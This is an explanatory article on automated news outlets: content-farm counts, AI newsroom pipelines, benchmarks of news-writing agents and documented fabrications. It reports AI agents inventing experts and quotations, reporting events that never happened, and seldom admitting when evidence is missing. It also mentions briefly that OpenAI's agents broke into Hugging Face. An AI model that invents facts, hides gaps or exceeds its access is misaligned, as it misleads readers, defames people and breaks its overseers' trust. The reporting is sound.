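# Fully automated publications and what keeps their editorial standards from decaying

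## What an automated publication is, and what it means for its standards to decay

An automated publication is a news outlet, such as a website, newsletter or broadcast channel, in which software chooses, writes and publishes the stories, and people intervene rarely or never. The operator is the person or company that sets it up, pays for it and takes the profit. Traditional newsrooms rely on editors to keep false or unfair material from being published, while an automated publication has to rely on written instructions and automatic checks. It is an open question whether these can maintain quality for months.

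### From templates to language models

Software wrote news long before chatbots did. Thomson Reuters announced in 2006 that it would automate some of its online financial stories. From 2014, the Associated Press used software from Automated Insights to publish quarterly company results. It also used the firm's software to cover about 10,000 minor league baseball games a year. The technique was simple and fast. The program read a table of data, such as a box score or an earnings statement, picked one of several article structures that people had written in advance, ordered the key points, and filled in the names and figures. When an earthquake struck California in 2014, a program called Quakebot had a report on the *Los Angeles Times* site less than three minutes after the shaking stopped.

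Template software can go wrong in only a few ways. The data may be bad, or the template may not fit the case well. The software cannot make up a quotation, because it only fills in sentences that someone prepared. For the same reason, it cannot cover anything that does not arrive as a table.

Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write new text on request, removed both limits at once. They can write about any subject, working from a press release, a rival's article or just a headline. They can also produce fabrications, which are published claims with no basis in any source. At first, people edited the models' text before publishing it. When *The Guardian* ran an essay by the model GPT-3 in September 2020, its editors picked and spliced the passages. By April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, some operators had stopped doing this. *Rise of the Newsbots*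 (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) describes an article on CelebritiesDeaths.com that announced the death of President Biden and then, further down, printed the chatbot's refusal to write such a story, so evidently nobody had read it before publication.

### Four degrees of automation

The word "automated" covers at least four arrangements. What separates them is the point at which a person last exercises judgement.

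With templates, a person writes the sentences in advance and software fills them in, perhaps thousands of times, with nobody reading the individual stories. StatSheet, a college basketball site, ran entirely on such a program. No human edited it day to day, but people had written all of its wording.

A second arrangement has a language model draft the story and a person edit and approve it. The publication's standards then depend on how much that person actually edits. At Quartz, a business news site, the person cannot be editing much. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on October 8, 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and put that reporter's output at around 20,000 words a day. Over an eight-hour day, 52 articles leave about nine minutes to find, write and check each one.

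Another arrangement is publication by default, in which the software publishes unless a human steps in. A person may choose the topics, watch a dashboard or take stories down after a complaint. The results may sometimes be identical to those of the edited draft, but an inattentive editor there holds up the news, while an inattentive overseer here lets every story through.

The last kind of outlet has no human involved at all, and nobody reads its stories before or after they appear. Such outlets are rare. Most outlets that people call fully automated have a person somewhere, even if that person only writes the instructions, pays the bills and answers the occasional email. The founder of GetIntoKnowledge.com, one of the sites in *Rise of the Newsbots*, told Sadeghi and Arvanitis that its content was "published manually under human supervision", but did not elaborate. Such claims are hard to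 test from outside. Asking which decisions a person still makes, and how long they spend on each, is more useful than asking whether a human is involved.

### The standards at issue

Newsrooms word their codes differently, but six standards recur.

Accuracy means that every checkable statement in a story is true. Attribution means telling readers where information came from and crediting other people's reporting. Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist at the news site Next, has tracked AI-generated news sites since 2024. Drawing on his work, Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that more than 40 French media outlets took legal action against one site that plagiarised some 6,000 articles a day.

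An honest byline names the real person who did the work or labels it as produced by software. Independence means advertisers, owners and political sponsors do not dictate coverage. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites for reliability, has linked 358 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose websites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

Fairness requires an outlet to describe the people and companies in a story honestly and give them a chance to answer accusations. Manach told Jordaan about a search-engine specialist who published thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat. The sixth standard is correction. When a story is wrong, the outlet changes it and tells readers what was wrong.

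An automated publication can't check all of these standards by examining its drafts. Software can compare a draft with its sources, so it can at least partly check accuracy and attribution before publication. But a single draft doesn't show whether its byline is false or whether the operator is independent. Fairness may require somebody to contact the accused and wait for an answer, while correction begins after the story is out and depends on someone or something taking complaints seriously. A system could score well on accuracy and attribution and have nothing in place for the other standards.

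### Three conditions that look alike

An outlet's standards can decay only if it had standards to begin with. How it came to publish a bad article is therefore central to the question of decay, though it makes no difference to a reader who lands on the article.

Some outlets never had standards. In October 2025, a site calling itself "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. NewsGuard pointed out that Coca-Cola is not a Super Bowl sponsor, but the article carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. There is no sign that this site's standards had declined, and better checking software would not help an operator who does not want to use it.

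Other outlets had standards until an owner dropped them. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI-written stories under invented authors. *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports dozens of acquired publications, thousands of articles and more than 50 author personas, many with made-up credentials. When the reporters asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles, and it later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". According to GIJN, it kept publishing AI-generated stories, but under "editorial team" bylines or the names of real people. On September 30, 2026, Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling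 News Sites* that the company had halted publication, at least for the time being.

Quartz is a milder case of the same thing. The Canadian software company Redbrick bought it in 2025, and Waugh thinks the stream of rewritten stories is part of a strategy that favours newsletters over the website. The newsletters still appear to carry original journalism, so Redbrick seems to be deliberately publishing at two levels of quality under one brand name.

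The third and least familiar condition is drift, a gradual change in what a system publishes that nobody decided on. Suppose an operator launches an automated site with a written rule that every story needs two independent sources. A year later, most of its stories rest on one. The operator has not changed the rule and still wants it followed, but nobody has checked whether the stories comply.

Drift and a deliberate lowering of standards can produce the same visible symptoms, such as thinner sourcing and more rewrites. They can be told apart by checking whether anyone changed the instructions, staffing or budget before the output changed. Some cases fall in between. An owner who stops paying for checks has made a choice, but may not have intended, or even foreseen, the results.

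GIJN instead sorts outlets by blame, into those that use fake AI journalism intentionally, those that let it spread through poor oversight, and those fooled by clever fakes. Poor oversight makes drift more likely, but a neglected outlet can also start out bad and stay equally bad.

The distinction affects whether written norms can replace editors. A rule inside the system might well stop drift if something measures whether the output still follows it, but it can't protect against the operator, who can delete it. Press investigations mostly find operators acting deliberately, probably in part because of how reporters work. Reporters can date the sale of a news site or trace an invented author's photograph. To find drift, someone has to compare an outlet's stories from different months against one fixed standard, and few people have had a reason to do that.

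### How many there are

The most widely quoted figures are NewsGuard's counts of AI content farms, which are sites that publish large amounts of undisclosed AI-written text made to look like human work, usually for advertising money or propaganda. Sadeghi and Arvanitis found 49 in April 2023, and NewsGuard (2023) had counted 125 by May 19. The total had passed 600 by December, according to George Washington University's *Websites Containing AI-Generated Fake Articles Increased Over 1,000% Since May* (2023), a tip sheet for reporters. In March 2026 NewsGuard reported 3,006 sites, more than double the total a year earlier, with 300 to 500 new ones appearing each month.

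That makes a sixty-fold increase in under three years. The trouble is that the definition changed along the way.

| | Older tracker, from May 2023 | Detection system of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | Clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content | An AI detector attributes a substantial portion of the content to AI |
| Human oversight | Strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight | No such criterion |
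| Appearance | An average reader *could* assume that humans write it | An average reader *would* assume that humans write it |
| Disclosure | The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI | The same |

A site that hides its use of AI but has a person edit every article counts as a content farm under the new rules, though it did not under the older ones. The change from "could" to "would" narrows the definition slightly, but it can hardly offset the loss of a whole criterion. However, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a page by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues that NewsGuard updated five days after announcing the new system, gives the same total of 3,006 and states that every site meets all four of the older criteria. Analysts may have checked each site for oversight and the announcement left this out, or the page may have kept its old wording.

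The method of finding sites also changed, and this may matter more. In 2023 Sadeghi and Arvanitis searched for phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse a request, such as "as an AI language model", and all 49 sites had published at least one. Those phrases were also the main evidence that no human was reading the copy, but any operator can filter them out, so the search finds only careless ones. The 2026 system starts with a detector made by Pangram Labs, and analysts then remove the false positives. The detector estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text but doesn't measure whether anyone edited it, which may be why NewsGuard dropped the oversight criterion. Because the new method is better at finding sites, some of the 300 to 500 "new" sites a month may be old ones that NewsGuard has only now found.

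So the sixty-fold figure is not reliable as a multiple, but the growth is real. Pew Research Center ran the same detector over 490,000 English-language web pages from different years, so its results can be compared over time. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 1.09% of .com pages in early 2021 and 9.35% in early 2026. Most of the 2021 detections were presumably false alarms, since ChatGPT came out nearly two years later. The sample included web pages of every kind, not only news.

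Jordaan's article, republished on July 15, 2026, gives a somewhat newer, secondhand NewsGuard total of 3,749 sites in 16 languages. That is 743 more than in March, or about two months' growth at 300 to 500 sites a month, so either the figure dates from around May or growth had slowed.

Manach's list is far longer than NewsGuard's. He had about 75 sites in May 2024 and 1,000 in February 2025. Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites* put the figure above 4,000, and by mid-2026 it had reached 15,000 in French alone, four times NewsGuard's total for all languages. He told Jordaan that he doesn't use AI detectors because he thinks they make too many errors. Instead, he looks at ownership records, shared advertising accounts and implausible publishing rates. Because two serious efforts produced such different totals, NewsGuard's number is best read as a minimum.

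A count of sites is also a poor guide to how many people make the decisions. Fewer than 300 operators launched over three quarters of the sites on Manach's list, and some run more than a hundred each. Readers are also concentrated on a few sites. GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a release from a French association of online publishers, reports that just 232 of these sites drew 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million the previous October. The wording became stricter as the number rose. The first edition, GESTE's *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA* (2025), covered sites that AI wrote "wholly or partly", while the second covers sites that are mostly AI-generated.

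The NewsGuard and French lists both cover sites that conceal their use of AI. NewsGuard's definition excludes an outlet that tells its readers that software writes everything, and Jordaan notes that none of the sites on Manach's list is open about using AI. So nobody has counted the automated publications that disclose what they are, which are the ones most likely to have standards worth preserving.

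## How an automated newsroom produces a story

In early August 2026, OpenAI gave a surprise talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, about how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a language model that software lets act by itself over several steps, for example by running searches and opening web pages.) Reporters in the room hurried to publish the main revelation, that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. RuntimeWire, a technology news site that Ryan Merket runs alone from Austin, Texas, had nobody at the conference but published first. Its story appeared more than three hours before WIRED's, according to WIRED.

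In Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, Merket says he was scrolling through X when he saw a photograph from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that contained a QR code for the talk's live captions. Merket captured the transcript and submitted it to his software, which did further research, then drafted, edited and fact-checked an article. The article was online about six minutes later.

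So a person found the story and software wrote it, which is common at RuntimeWire. *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* (Salkever) reports the site's own estimate that about half its stories begin with something Merket spots. The rest come through an automatic pipeline, which *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes as an assignment editor, a reporter and a copy desk, all of them agents.

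World Pulse Now, a site from the company Betron Labs, organises what other outlets report into running stories rather than looking for scoops. Banafea (2026) explains its design in *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence*. People set the system's goals and limits, but nobody picks the individual headlines, summaries or rankings.

### Watching the sources

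Newsrooms had software to monitor their sources several years before language models could write whole articles. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the BBC's Juicer monitored 850 news feeds around the world and tagged the articles, while Reuters' News Tracer searched social media for breaking news and rated how newsworthy it was.

RuntimeWire's version runs every 30 seconds. A program finds the sources that are due for a check and fetches whatever is new from news feeds, web pages, Threads and lists of accounts on X. The site also draws on court databases, company filings and web forums. If a post on X opens a thread, the program collects the whole thread, up to about 50 posts, because the first post is often only a hook. Each item goes into a database as an unpublished candidate. The program also gives it a rough category, such as funding or product news, by matching patterns of words, which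 takes little computing but is often wrong. A language model reviews the candidate later.

This step collects candidate stories from a list of sources. It replaces the reporter who reads the wires all day, and software is better at that job because it can read every item without tiring. However, a person wrote the list, and the program will miss any news that those sources don't carry.

### Grouping reports of the same event

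One event can produce hundreds of articles. An editor can recognise that two reports with different headlines concern the same court ruling. Software usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two articles, the program can treat their lists as vectors *a* and *b* and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). A value near 1 means that the articles have much the same content.

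RuntimeWire groups articles mainly to remove duplicates, while World Pulse Now builds its stories from the groups. World Pulse Now compares each incoming article with the others by similarity, timing and how well the sources align. Once enough related articles accumulate to pass a threshold, it creates a lasting record for the story and attaches the earlier articles to it. New reports then update the record, which the system uses to write its summaries.

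Banafea illustrates this with a case study of one story from January 18 to 20, 2026. Three articles arrived on each of the first two days and seven on the third, when the system established the record. These add up to 13, but the paper's text gives the total as 12, from seven news organisations. The paper does not identify the event, state the threshold, or measure the accuracy of the grouping or the summaries. The case study is evidence that the software grouped some articles, but readers cannot tell whether those articles belonged together.

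Mistakes last longer when an automated newsroom keeps a lasting record of each story and draws on it for later summaries. If the record confuses two companies with similar names, the mistake can affect every later summary of that story, whereas the same confusion on a site that writes every article afresh causes an error in only one article.

Another concern is how the system weighs evidence. According to Banafea, details that recur across sources reinforce the record, while isolated details have less influence. This is sensible if the sources are independent, but many sites rewrite each other's work, as the French plagiarism cases show, and ten rewrites of one mistaken report could look like ten confirmations. An outlet that correctly reported something nobody else knew would count for less. A human editor can ask where the ten outlets got their information. Banafea's paper refers to independent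 sources throughout but does not explain how the system determines that they are independent.

### Choosing what to cover

RuntimeWire gives this decision to its assignment editor, which in May 2026 was GPT-5 mini, a small and fast model. After the software discards anything older than about 48 hours, the model takes up to 25 candidates at a time, sorts them, separates real developments from rehashed press releases, and scores what remains. Using a cheap model for bulk work saves money. RunAgentRun's *How We Built an Agent-Run News Site in 24 Hours* (2026) describes a similar division of work, with a strong model supervising and a cheaper one doing the daily research.

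RuntimeWire publishes very few of the candidate stories it considers. According to Merket's figures, which Ingram cites in *A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI*, the site published 1,627 articles, or 2.3% of 71,796 stories, in the first 11 weeks after its launch on May 15, 2026. Ingram describes all 71,796 as "written", but RuntimeWire writes up only the stories it has approved, so the number more likely counts candidates. If so, the system considered about 930 items a day and published 21.

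A 2.3% acceptance rate depends as much on how many sources the software scans as on how strictly it selects from them. Adding a few hundred worthless feeds would lower the rate without improving any article.

The assignment editor replaces news judgement, the sense of what matters to a particular readership. Salkever, who is editor-in-chief of the Agentic AI Foundation and an admirer of the site, thinks Merket has put some of this judgement into standing rules. The rules govern what the system monitors, what counts as newsworthy, what needs better sourcing and what has to come back to Merket. Traditional editors instead scale their judgement by hiring reporters and slowly teaching them the publication's priorities.

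If half the stories still start with something Merket noticed, his written rules clearly don't contain all of his news judgment. It is not obvious that any rule would have led the software from a photograph of a QR code to the captions of a conference talk. Merket also spent a week camping in Big Bend National Park, where he ran the site by text message from his phone. RuntimeWire published a little over 80 articles that week, according to Ingram, compared with a weekly average of 148 over its first 11 weeks. The trip may have fallen early, when output was lower anyway, but the drop is about what one would expect if the site had lost most of Merket's own finds.

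### Gathering sources and finding the background

The item that prompts a story rarely contains enough information to write it. Somebody has to get the original document, look up what happened before and decide what the reader needs to know. In the Black Hat case, Merket supplied the main source himself and the agents did additional research.

RuntimeWire's most ambitious sourcing is in its report on Project Parka, an unannounced meeting recorder from the AI company Anthropic, which drew on code in Anthropic's desktop application. RuntimeWire switched on the hidden feature's settings, found that the interface still did not appear, and concluded that the product might change or never be released. It also published cryptographic hashes of the files, which let others confirm they are examining the same version. This is better attribution than most human reporting offers. But the site labels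 the story as Merket's original reporting and does not disclose how much of the investigation the agents did, so the story is weak evidence of what they can do unaided.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the search for background directly in *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*. Their benchmark, NewsAgent, has 6,237 tasks built from BBC and Associated Press articles of June and July 2025. They split each article into firsthand material, such as descriptions of the event and quotations, and historical material, such as earlier developments. The agent received the headline, the date and the firsthand material, and had to find the history by searching a database with everything published after that date hidden. It could use up to 20 operations, each of which was a search, an insertion into its draft or a removal from it. It then rewrote the draft as an article.

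The agents mostly missed the background that the journalists had used. In the simpler of two setups, GPT-4o's searches found on average 29% of it, and only a third of what they returned was in the original article. When the agent had to choose an action first and fill in the details afterwards, a larger share of its results came from the article, but it found less than 10% of the background. These figures measure agreement with one journalist's choices, though, and Chien and colleagues stress that a different selection can make an equally good story.

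They therefore also compared the finished articles using GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that scores text against stated criteria. The human-written articles did not score highest. One of the stronger agents, Qwen3-32B, did well on importance and journalistic style by adding more history, though it is debatable whether that improved the articles. For example, the BBC reported that Liverpool had signed the midfielder Kirsty Maclean, who had 10 Scotland caps. The agent wrote "multiple caps" instead and added a sentence about a "bustling summer transfer window". The judge's choices matched human readers' choices on 72% of the pairs they had compared, where chance would give 50%, so its scores are only a rough guide to what readers prefer.

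No model in either setup ever removed anything from its draft. Chien and colleagues attribute this to the task, which gives the agent no feedback when a draft is wrong. The agents also had less need to cut than a newsroom would, since every passage in the database came from a real news story. But much of a human editor's work is cutting, so if an agent only adds, another part of the system has to cut.

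All five models in the study came out between July 2024 and April 2025, and today's models would very probably score higher. But the test was easier than the real job in one respect, because the agents started with a finished headline, so a human had already decided what the story was.

### Drafting, review and publication

RuntimeWire's reporter agent turns the gathered sources into an article, and the copy desk agent edits it. Software then adds tags, an illustration and links to the companies and people involved. The writing style is a setting, with options that include "Bloomberg" and "contrarian". The Dissent, a San Francisco news site that Dakota Carrasco runs in his spare time, gives its agents names and personalities. Its City Hall reporter, Bex Connolly, is supposed to be "skeptical without being snide". Unlike Brown Brothers Media, which invented its authors, The Dissent is open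 about using agents, and it states who wrote and reviewed each story and what the story was built from. Ingram points out that named agents make it easier to see when one of them starts behaving differently from the others. At RuntimeWire, every story carries Merket's own byline, which tells readers who is responsible for the story but not who or what wrote it.

The draft then reaches the publication gate, the rule that determines whether it is published, sent back or held. Traditionally, an editor reads the piece before making this decision. Merket usually does too, but if the agents determine that a story poses few legal risks, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. Salkever reports that Merket made the final decision on roughly six in ten stories over a recent month. At 21 articles a day, that means the software alone decides to publish about eight. RuntimeWire states on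 its ethics page that "the pipeline starts and ends with people", which is not true of those eight.

Sorting stories by legal risk shows Merket the ones that could hurt him, and probably also the ones most likely to hurt somebody else, but it is an odd way to check accuracy. An article that gets the price of a new product wrong or misdates a funding round is unlikely to bring a lawsuit, so it can go through without his review. The separate fact-checking step has to catch these routine errors.

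Speed also makes fairness harder. Merket told WIRED that he contacts the companies and people in his stories for comment before publication, but six minutes is hardly enough time for anyone to reply. This mattered little for the Black Hat story, because OpenAI was describing its own conduct in public, but it would have mattered a great deal if the transcript had contained an accusation against someone who wasn't there.

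Reviewers disagreed about the finished article. WIRED found a typo in the line under the headline and thought the article strangely emphasized that the agents had rebuilt a message board, when the real news was that they had created one at all. Gizmodo called the tone flat and mechanical. Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, thought the 1,500-word piece was clear and comprehensive and would not have guessed that AI wrote it. All three judged the writing and news sense, but none mentions checking the article line by line against the transcript, so its accuracy remains unmeasured.

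World Pulse Now has no comparable moment of publication. Its output changes whenever new reports arrive, so there is never a final draft to approve. Banafea does not describe anyone reading the summaries before readers see them.

### Whether a team of agents works better than one

RuntimeWire copies the division of labour in a human newsroom. One model could also do the whole job in a single run, which would be faster and leave less to go wrong between steps. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) compared four ways of arranging the work. All four used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the same tools for searching the web, extracting pages and assessing sources. In January 2026, each design attempted the same 50 tasks once without human help, for a total of 200 runs. The tasks came in five levels of ten: verifying a fact, summarising an event, building a timeline, analysing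 sources, and investigating hidden connections such as conflicts of interest.

| Design | How it works | Mean time | Mean accuracy | Perfect scores | Sources cited per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team (CrewAI) | A researcher, a writer and an editor, who can ask for revisions | 60.5 s | 84.7% | 35 of 50 | 2.5 |
| Fixed sequence (LangChain) | Five stages, each working on the output of the one before | 30.0 s | 76.9% | 29 of 50 | 3.0 |
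| Single agent (Claude) | One continuous process with no set stages | 35.5 s | 75.5% | 28 of 50 | 4.2 |
| Loop (AutoGPT) | One agent that repeats its work until it rates the result as satisfactory | 35.0 s | 70.6% | 27 of 50 | 3.5 |

The team took about twice as long as the fastest design, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

The paper's abstract recommends "multi-agent for accuracy", but its test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the four designs (p = .066, against the usual threshold of .05). If the designs were equally accurate, differences at least this large would still turn up in about one experiment in fifteen.

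The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The test uses a statistic called F, which compares the variation between the designs with the variation within them. The paper reports F = 2.43 for accuracy, but its published means and standard deviations give about 3.4, which would be significant (roughly p = .02). The same calculation reproduces the paper's figure for time exactly, so the mistake must be in the accuracy data or in that one test. Even with the higher value, the clearest difference is between the team and the loop, and the team's lead of 7.8 points over the fixed sequence could still be due to chance. Comparing the designs task by task would have been more sensitive, since they all did the same 50 tasks, and repeating the runs would have shown how much each design's results vary.

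A bigger problem is how the paper measures "accuracy". On the fact-verification tasks, accuracy meant getting a yes-or-no answer right. For everything else, software used text similarity and keyword matching to estimate how many key facts from a prepared answer appeared in the output. This mostly detects omissions, so an article with all the right facts and one invented quotation would probably score well, even though any newsroom would consider it a serious failure. The paper's 100% success rate means only that every run finished without a technical error.

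With those cautions, there is some evidence that a team helps most on harder work. Every design scored above 85% on simple fact verification. On the investigative tasks the team scored 78% and the loop 64%, and on source analysis the team was about 12 points ahead of the others. Kraishan and colleagues credit the editor agent, but they did not run the team without it, so the benefit could equally have come from the researcher or the extra time.

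The team also drew on the narrowest range of sources. It cited 94 different websites over the 50 tasks, compared with 139 for the single agent, and a fifth of its citations were to Wikipedia. It averaged 2.5 sources per task, which would barely meet a rule requiring two sources for every story, and would not meet it if those sources had copied from the same place.

Only the single agent kept a record of what it had looked at and left out. It consulted an average of 15 sources per task and cited 4.2. Kraishan and colleagues report this as a rejection rate of 71.7% and compare it to a classic 1950 study of how a newspaper editor selected stories from the wire. But the agent never extracted the full text of 8 of the 15 sources, so it dropped them based on little more than a search result. It examined the other 7 or so properly and cited about 60% of them. High-authority sources had the highest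 citation rate, at 64%, compared with 18% for personal blogs.

No such figures exist for the other three designs, because their off-the-shelf frameworks handled searches internally and logged nothing. An operator who builds on one of these frameworks without adding a log cannot later reconstruct why a story relied on one source and ignored another. That makes it harder to notice if the sourcing gets thinner over the months.

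All four designs rarely reported failure. Even the team fell short of a perfect score on 15 of its 50 tasks, yet at most 8% of any design's outputs included an explicit statement that the agent could not find or do something. Kraishan and colleagues suspect that the model's training causes this, because it may reward definite answers. If so, rearranging the agents will not fix the problem, and an operator who wants a story held when evidence is missing can't rely on the reporter agent to flag the gap.

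## Where false material enters: documented fabrications

Agents that cannot find evidence for a story rarely report the gap, and because they still have to turn in an article, they may fill the gap with false material. Software can also choose an event that never happened, misread a genuine source, illustrate a real crime with a fake photograph, or repeat another site's false story. The point of entry matters because a check that stops one of these errors often does nothing about the others. Operators publish little about their software, so in most of the cases below the point of entry is inferred from what appeared on the site.

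### Experts who do not exist

In the spring of 2026 a site called News-USA Today, which is unrelated to *USA Today*, quoted five supposed experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, in about two months. The EFF employs nobody by the names the site gave, which were Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. The group tried the contacts listed on the site and got no reply, Josh Richman writes in *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026), a Techdirt post that first ran on the EFF's own blog. On June 9 the site went on to quote an EFF executive director called Jared Cohen, but the EFF has no director by that name.

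One of the stories was about police use of Flock surveillance cameras, a subject a reporter might well call the EFF about. Others were about a family's appeal for a son missing in Japan and a 3D model of a video-game character. The last one's web address includes the words "bringing my favorite character to life", which reads like the title of a hobbyist's forum post. If the software was turning such posts into news, it may have had to generate a whole article from a sentence or two of material.

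Looking up the six names on the EFF's website would have exposed them. A more general check, which requires no knowledge of the EFF, is for the software to keep the text of every source it used and reject any quotation that does not appear there word for word. The site could have used genuine quotations for free, because the EFF lets anyone reuse original material from its website. On its "about" page, News-USA Today promises in writing "factual reporting grounded in verifiable sources and public documents", but evidently nothing in its production process enforces that standard.

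### Why a model fills the gap

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it estimates how likely every possible next word is, given all the words before it, and picks one of the likelier ones. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The preceding words include any source material the software has given the model. If a source contains a spokesperson's name, that name becomes by far the most likely continuation. If no source contains one, the probability spreads over whatever usually comes at that point in a news story, and the model still picks something. In a story about police cameras, "according to" is often followed by a privacy expert. The EFF is a likely employer, and a job title, a common first name and a common surname follow. The result is a description of a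 person who doesn't exist, made of words that were each a reasonable choice.

A model can also learn to say that it doesn't know, but much of its training discourages this. Kalai and colleagues, a group at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that training and testing reward guessing. Their explanation appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer instead lost *k* points, guessing would raise its average score only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model would have to be more than 75% sure.

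News is much closer to the second kind of test, because inventing an expert can wreck a reputation, while leaving one out only makes a story a bit dull. But assistants behave as if they were taking the first kind. In the EBU's study, they declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots left 31% of its news questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search.

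Chatbots' guesses about the news are often right, too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC stories. With web search turned off, the models couldn't look up events that happened after their training ended, but they still chose the right one of five options 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. An editor can't rely on invented details to look odd, because a model that guesses well will invent plausible ones.

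Models invent quotations especially often. News stories nearly always contain one, so a model is likely to produce one even when the sources don't. Naming a real organisation makes the invented speaker seem credible. Readers can check the speaker's name and job but little else, because a statement such as "the technology raises concerns" can't be looked up.

Good sources don't entirely remove the risk, because a model may paraphrase what somebody said and present the paraphrase as a quotation. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a Birmingham refuse collectors' strike, the assistant had a BBC article in which a union leader condemned "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". It quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". It also supplied quotations from the union and the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. Human newsrooms can make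 the same mistake with AI tools. According to Press Gazette, *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation from him.

### Events that never happened and sources misread

On February 13, 2026, Surrey Speak, a site that covers the Vancouver area, reported that William Azaroff had resigned as executive director of his political party, OneCity, over old tweets about race and Indigenous identity. He had never held that job, and he told a reporter that he had never written anything like the tweets described. OneCity had in fact just chosen him as its candidate for mayor. *Inside a Surrey ‘Local News’ Site Run by AI* (Vescera, 2026), an investigation for Canada's Investigative Journalism Foundation, found that AI appeared to write most of the site.

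Azaroff's team wondered whether a political opponent was behind the story, but Azaroff doubted that an opponent would get so much obviously wrong. Dimitris Dimitriadis, who runs research at NewsGuard, suspects that the software picked up Azaroff's name when it trended after the nomination and generated a story from it. In that case, the falsehood entered when the software selected the topic. The software had a popular search term but no event to report, and politicians' names often trend because they have won something or done something wrong.

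Looking up Azaroff's job would have stopped this story, as would a rule requiring a document or an on-the-record source for any accusation against a named person. RuntimeWire's practice of sending legally risky stories to a human would probably have caught it too.

NewsBreak made a similar mistake two years earlier. Boing Boing's *AI-generated article hallucinates Christmas Day murder in small New Jersey town* (2024) describes the news app's account of a killing in Bridgeton, New Jersey. The local police saw the story circulating on social media and announced that nothing like it had happened at Christmas or in recent memory. The article had no named author, and a note at the bottom warned that AI had helped with it and asked readers to verify critical information themselves, though they had far less opportunity to do so than the site did. A rule requiring a police statement or court record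 for every reported murder would have held the story back.

A false premise can also come from the assignment itself. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of questions about American and Canadian news, for example by crediting a statement to the wrong person. Four chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the original questions correctly fell to between 19% and 70%, and the worst of them accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) explains that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly because its searches often turned up the right facts. A reporter agent that receives a false topic from an assignment editor faces much the same problem, and may need an explicit way to reject the assignment as well as the ability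 to recognize the error.

News 24's story that Coca-Cola threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship has a false premise of this kind, because Coca-Cola had no such sponsorship. The threat was supposedly a response to the choice of the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny for the half-time show. Checking the list of sponsors would have exposed the error, whether the software invented the threat or a person fed it in. A checker that focused on the threat might have searched for a denial, found none, and let the story through.

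In other cases the software misreported a real event. Surrey Speak reported that unionised Amazon workers at a warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, had won a big raise through collective bargaining. They did get a raise, but they have never had a collective agreement. Their union had complained to a tribunal that Amazon left them out of an increase it had already given to non-union staff. Unions usually win raises through collective bargaining, so a model with only a vague account of the case might well add that explanation.

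Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* describes a worse error at Hoodline, another local news site. Hoodline published an article saying that the county's district attorney had been charged with murder, and Google News recommended it to a reader in the county. The article cited the official X account of the district attorney's office. Most likely, the office had posted about a man it was prosecuting, and the software confused the district attorney with the accused. Comparing each claim with the original source would have caught both this error and the Amazon one. Checking only that the right names and words appeared in the source would have missed the Hoodline error, because the post presumably contained both "district attorney" and "murder".

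### Pictures of real victims

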